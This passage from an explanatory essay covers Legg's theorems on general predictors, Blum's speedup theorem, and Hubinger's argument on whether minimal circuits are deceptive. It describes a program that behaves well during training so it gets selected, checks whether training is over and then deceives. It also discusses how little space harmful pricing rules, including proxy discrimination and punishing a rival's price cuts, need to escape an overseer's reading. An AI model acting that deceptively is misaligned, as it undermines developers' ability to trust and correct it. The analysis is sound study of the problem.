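The proof uses a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each digit it guesses, forever. The predictor therefore gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instruction to reverse its guesses takes 50, this sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050. So the predictor can't learn every sequence up to that complexity, even with unlimited time and data. A longer predictor can learn this sequence, but reversing its guesses produces a new sequence that it can't learn.

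The theorem applies only to predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity. A program that always guesses 0 learns a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros, although the sequence is far more complex than the program. Legg also proves that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program can produce the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. The predictor tries all programs up to n bits long and copies the first one that fits the digits so far. After 100 digits this could take about 10^60 steps, so the predictor is too slow to use even though its code is short. The sequences that force a predictor to be long are practically impossible to compute.

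Complexity in this sense doesn't make something unreadable either. A telephone directory is complex because no short program generates it, yet anyone can look up a number in it. The theorem fits the essay's claim that a general predictor must be complicated, but it doesn't prove that a useful predictor must be complicated, or that people couldn't read a complicated one.

Legg's second theorem shows that a given system of mathematics can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n once n passes some threshold, even though such predictors exist. The threshold is probably around 1,000 bits. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Developers can still prove narrower claims, such as that VIPER's repaired tree never loses at toy Pong.

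The essay also cites a theorem by Manuel Blum, which shows that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a faster one. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* explains that in the proof, the faster programs store more and more answers in a table. Some of these answers are facts that nobody can prove, such as that a certain program never stops. The commenter argues that there is a fastest program among those that standard mathematics can prove correct. This makes the theorem weak evidence about programs that people could build.

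### Can the smallest solution have its own aims?

A developer might hope that a very small program has no room for a process with aims of its own. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether this is true of the smallest circuit that solves a task. A circuit consists of simple logic gates without loops, so its size measures the total computation behind a decision. The length of a program does not measure this, because a ten-line program with a loop can run for a billion steps.

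In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) reports Christiano's earlier argument that the shortest program for a hard task could be deceptive. It might be a powerful search with a simple aim. Most simple aims aren't what the developer wants, but a program with the wrong aim could behave well during training so that the developer selects it. It would then need extra gates to keep checking whether training was over, so the smallest circuit might omit both the check and the deception.

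Hubinger argues that this hope fails if the tasks are varied enough. Suppose a circuit must sort photographs in any of a million ways, each time guided by a few examples. If wiring in each way of sorting takes 10,000 gates, the whole circuit needs 10 billion. If a circuit that learns from the examples needs only 1 billion, the smallest circuit will be one that learns. It will use whatever learning method takes the fewest gates, and that method may not find the smallest or safest policy for each task. The argument needs two assumptions:

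- For some natural set of tasks, the smallest circuit searches for a good policy and then runs it.
- On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

The tasks can then be combined into a single task that starts by picking one of them at random. The same circuit is still the smallest, and it behaves deceptively whenever the bad task comes up.

One commenter points out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work equally well for circuits that print the word "banana". The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task has it too. Hubinger agrees that the proof is more general, and replies that the story about learning serves to make the assumptions plausible.

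Another commenter disputes the first assumption, arguing that if the smallest circuit drops every unnecessary calculation, it should also drop the search and contain the search's results instead. Hubinger answers that a table of results grows with each new task, while a learning method stays the same size. The commenter agrees for endless inputs but still expects direct rules of thumb to beat learning. In the photograph example, the number of tasks determines which solution is smaller. Wiring in 50,000 ways of sorting takes 500 million gates, which is smaller than the learning method. Above 100,000 ways, the learning method is smaller. The real figures are unknown because nobody can find the smallest circuit for an interesting task.

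A reply to Christiano gives a different counterexample, which doesn't require the circuit to learn. If the task is to predict an opponent who plans ahead, the smallest accurate circuit may have to plan as she does, and therefore contain her aims. If she knows which games the developer is using for training, she could play them in a way that makes the circuit fail later. This is a convincing example of a small circuit that contains aims, but the aims come from the person it predicts, and causing that failure requires her to know a lot about the training.

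### How much fits into a small rule

The space available in a short decision tree can be counted. A tree three questions deep has 7 questions and 8 endings. If each question is one of 200 possible splits and each ending has one of 8 prices, the number of trees is at most

200^7 × 8^8 ≈ 2.1 × 10^23

Picking one of them takes 7 × log₂ 200 + 8 × log₂ 8 = 53.5 + 24 = 77.5 bits, which rounds up to 78, or about ten letters of text at 8 bits per letter. A price table with 225 situations and 15 possible prices takes 225 × log₂ 15 ≈ 879 bits, or about 110 letters.

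Neither is large enough to hide much information. A list of 100 customers to overcharge, chosen freely from a million, takes about 1,470 bits, so it wouldn't fit in either. A program with 100 million lines of 30 characters each takes up 24 billion bits, as much as a neural network with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. Code is repetitive, so it contains less information than this, but a general program in plain code would still have plenty of room for hidden content.

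But harmful behaviour can take very little space. Checking whether a customer rents her home, which could stand in for ethnicity, takes 7.6 bits. The tables covering 225 situations that learned to punish price cuts fit in 879 bits each, because the other half of the behaviour was in the rival's table.

The count also assumes that the 200 splits use plain facts. A split that tests a neural network's demand score still adds only 7.6 bits to the tree, however large the network is. Small size also limits a program's behaviour much less when the program can loop or store what it learns. The tree stops after three tests, whereas the small predictor in Legg's proof eventually tries every possible program.

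The arguments about learners and circuits are therefore weak objections to a small frozen tree, which learns nothing after the overseer has read it and doesn't face so many tasks that it would need to learn. They apply much more strongly to a general system, even a frozen one in plain code, and to any system that keeps learning. If a seller refits the tree every night, a year's trees can contain up to 28,000 bits, and an overseer who read only the first tree has checked 78 of those bits.
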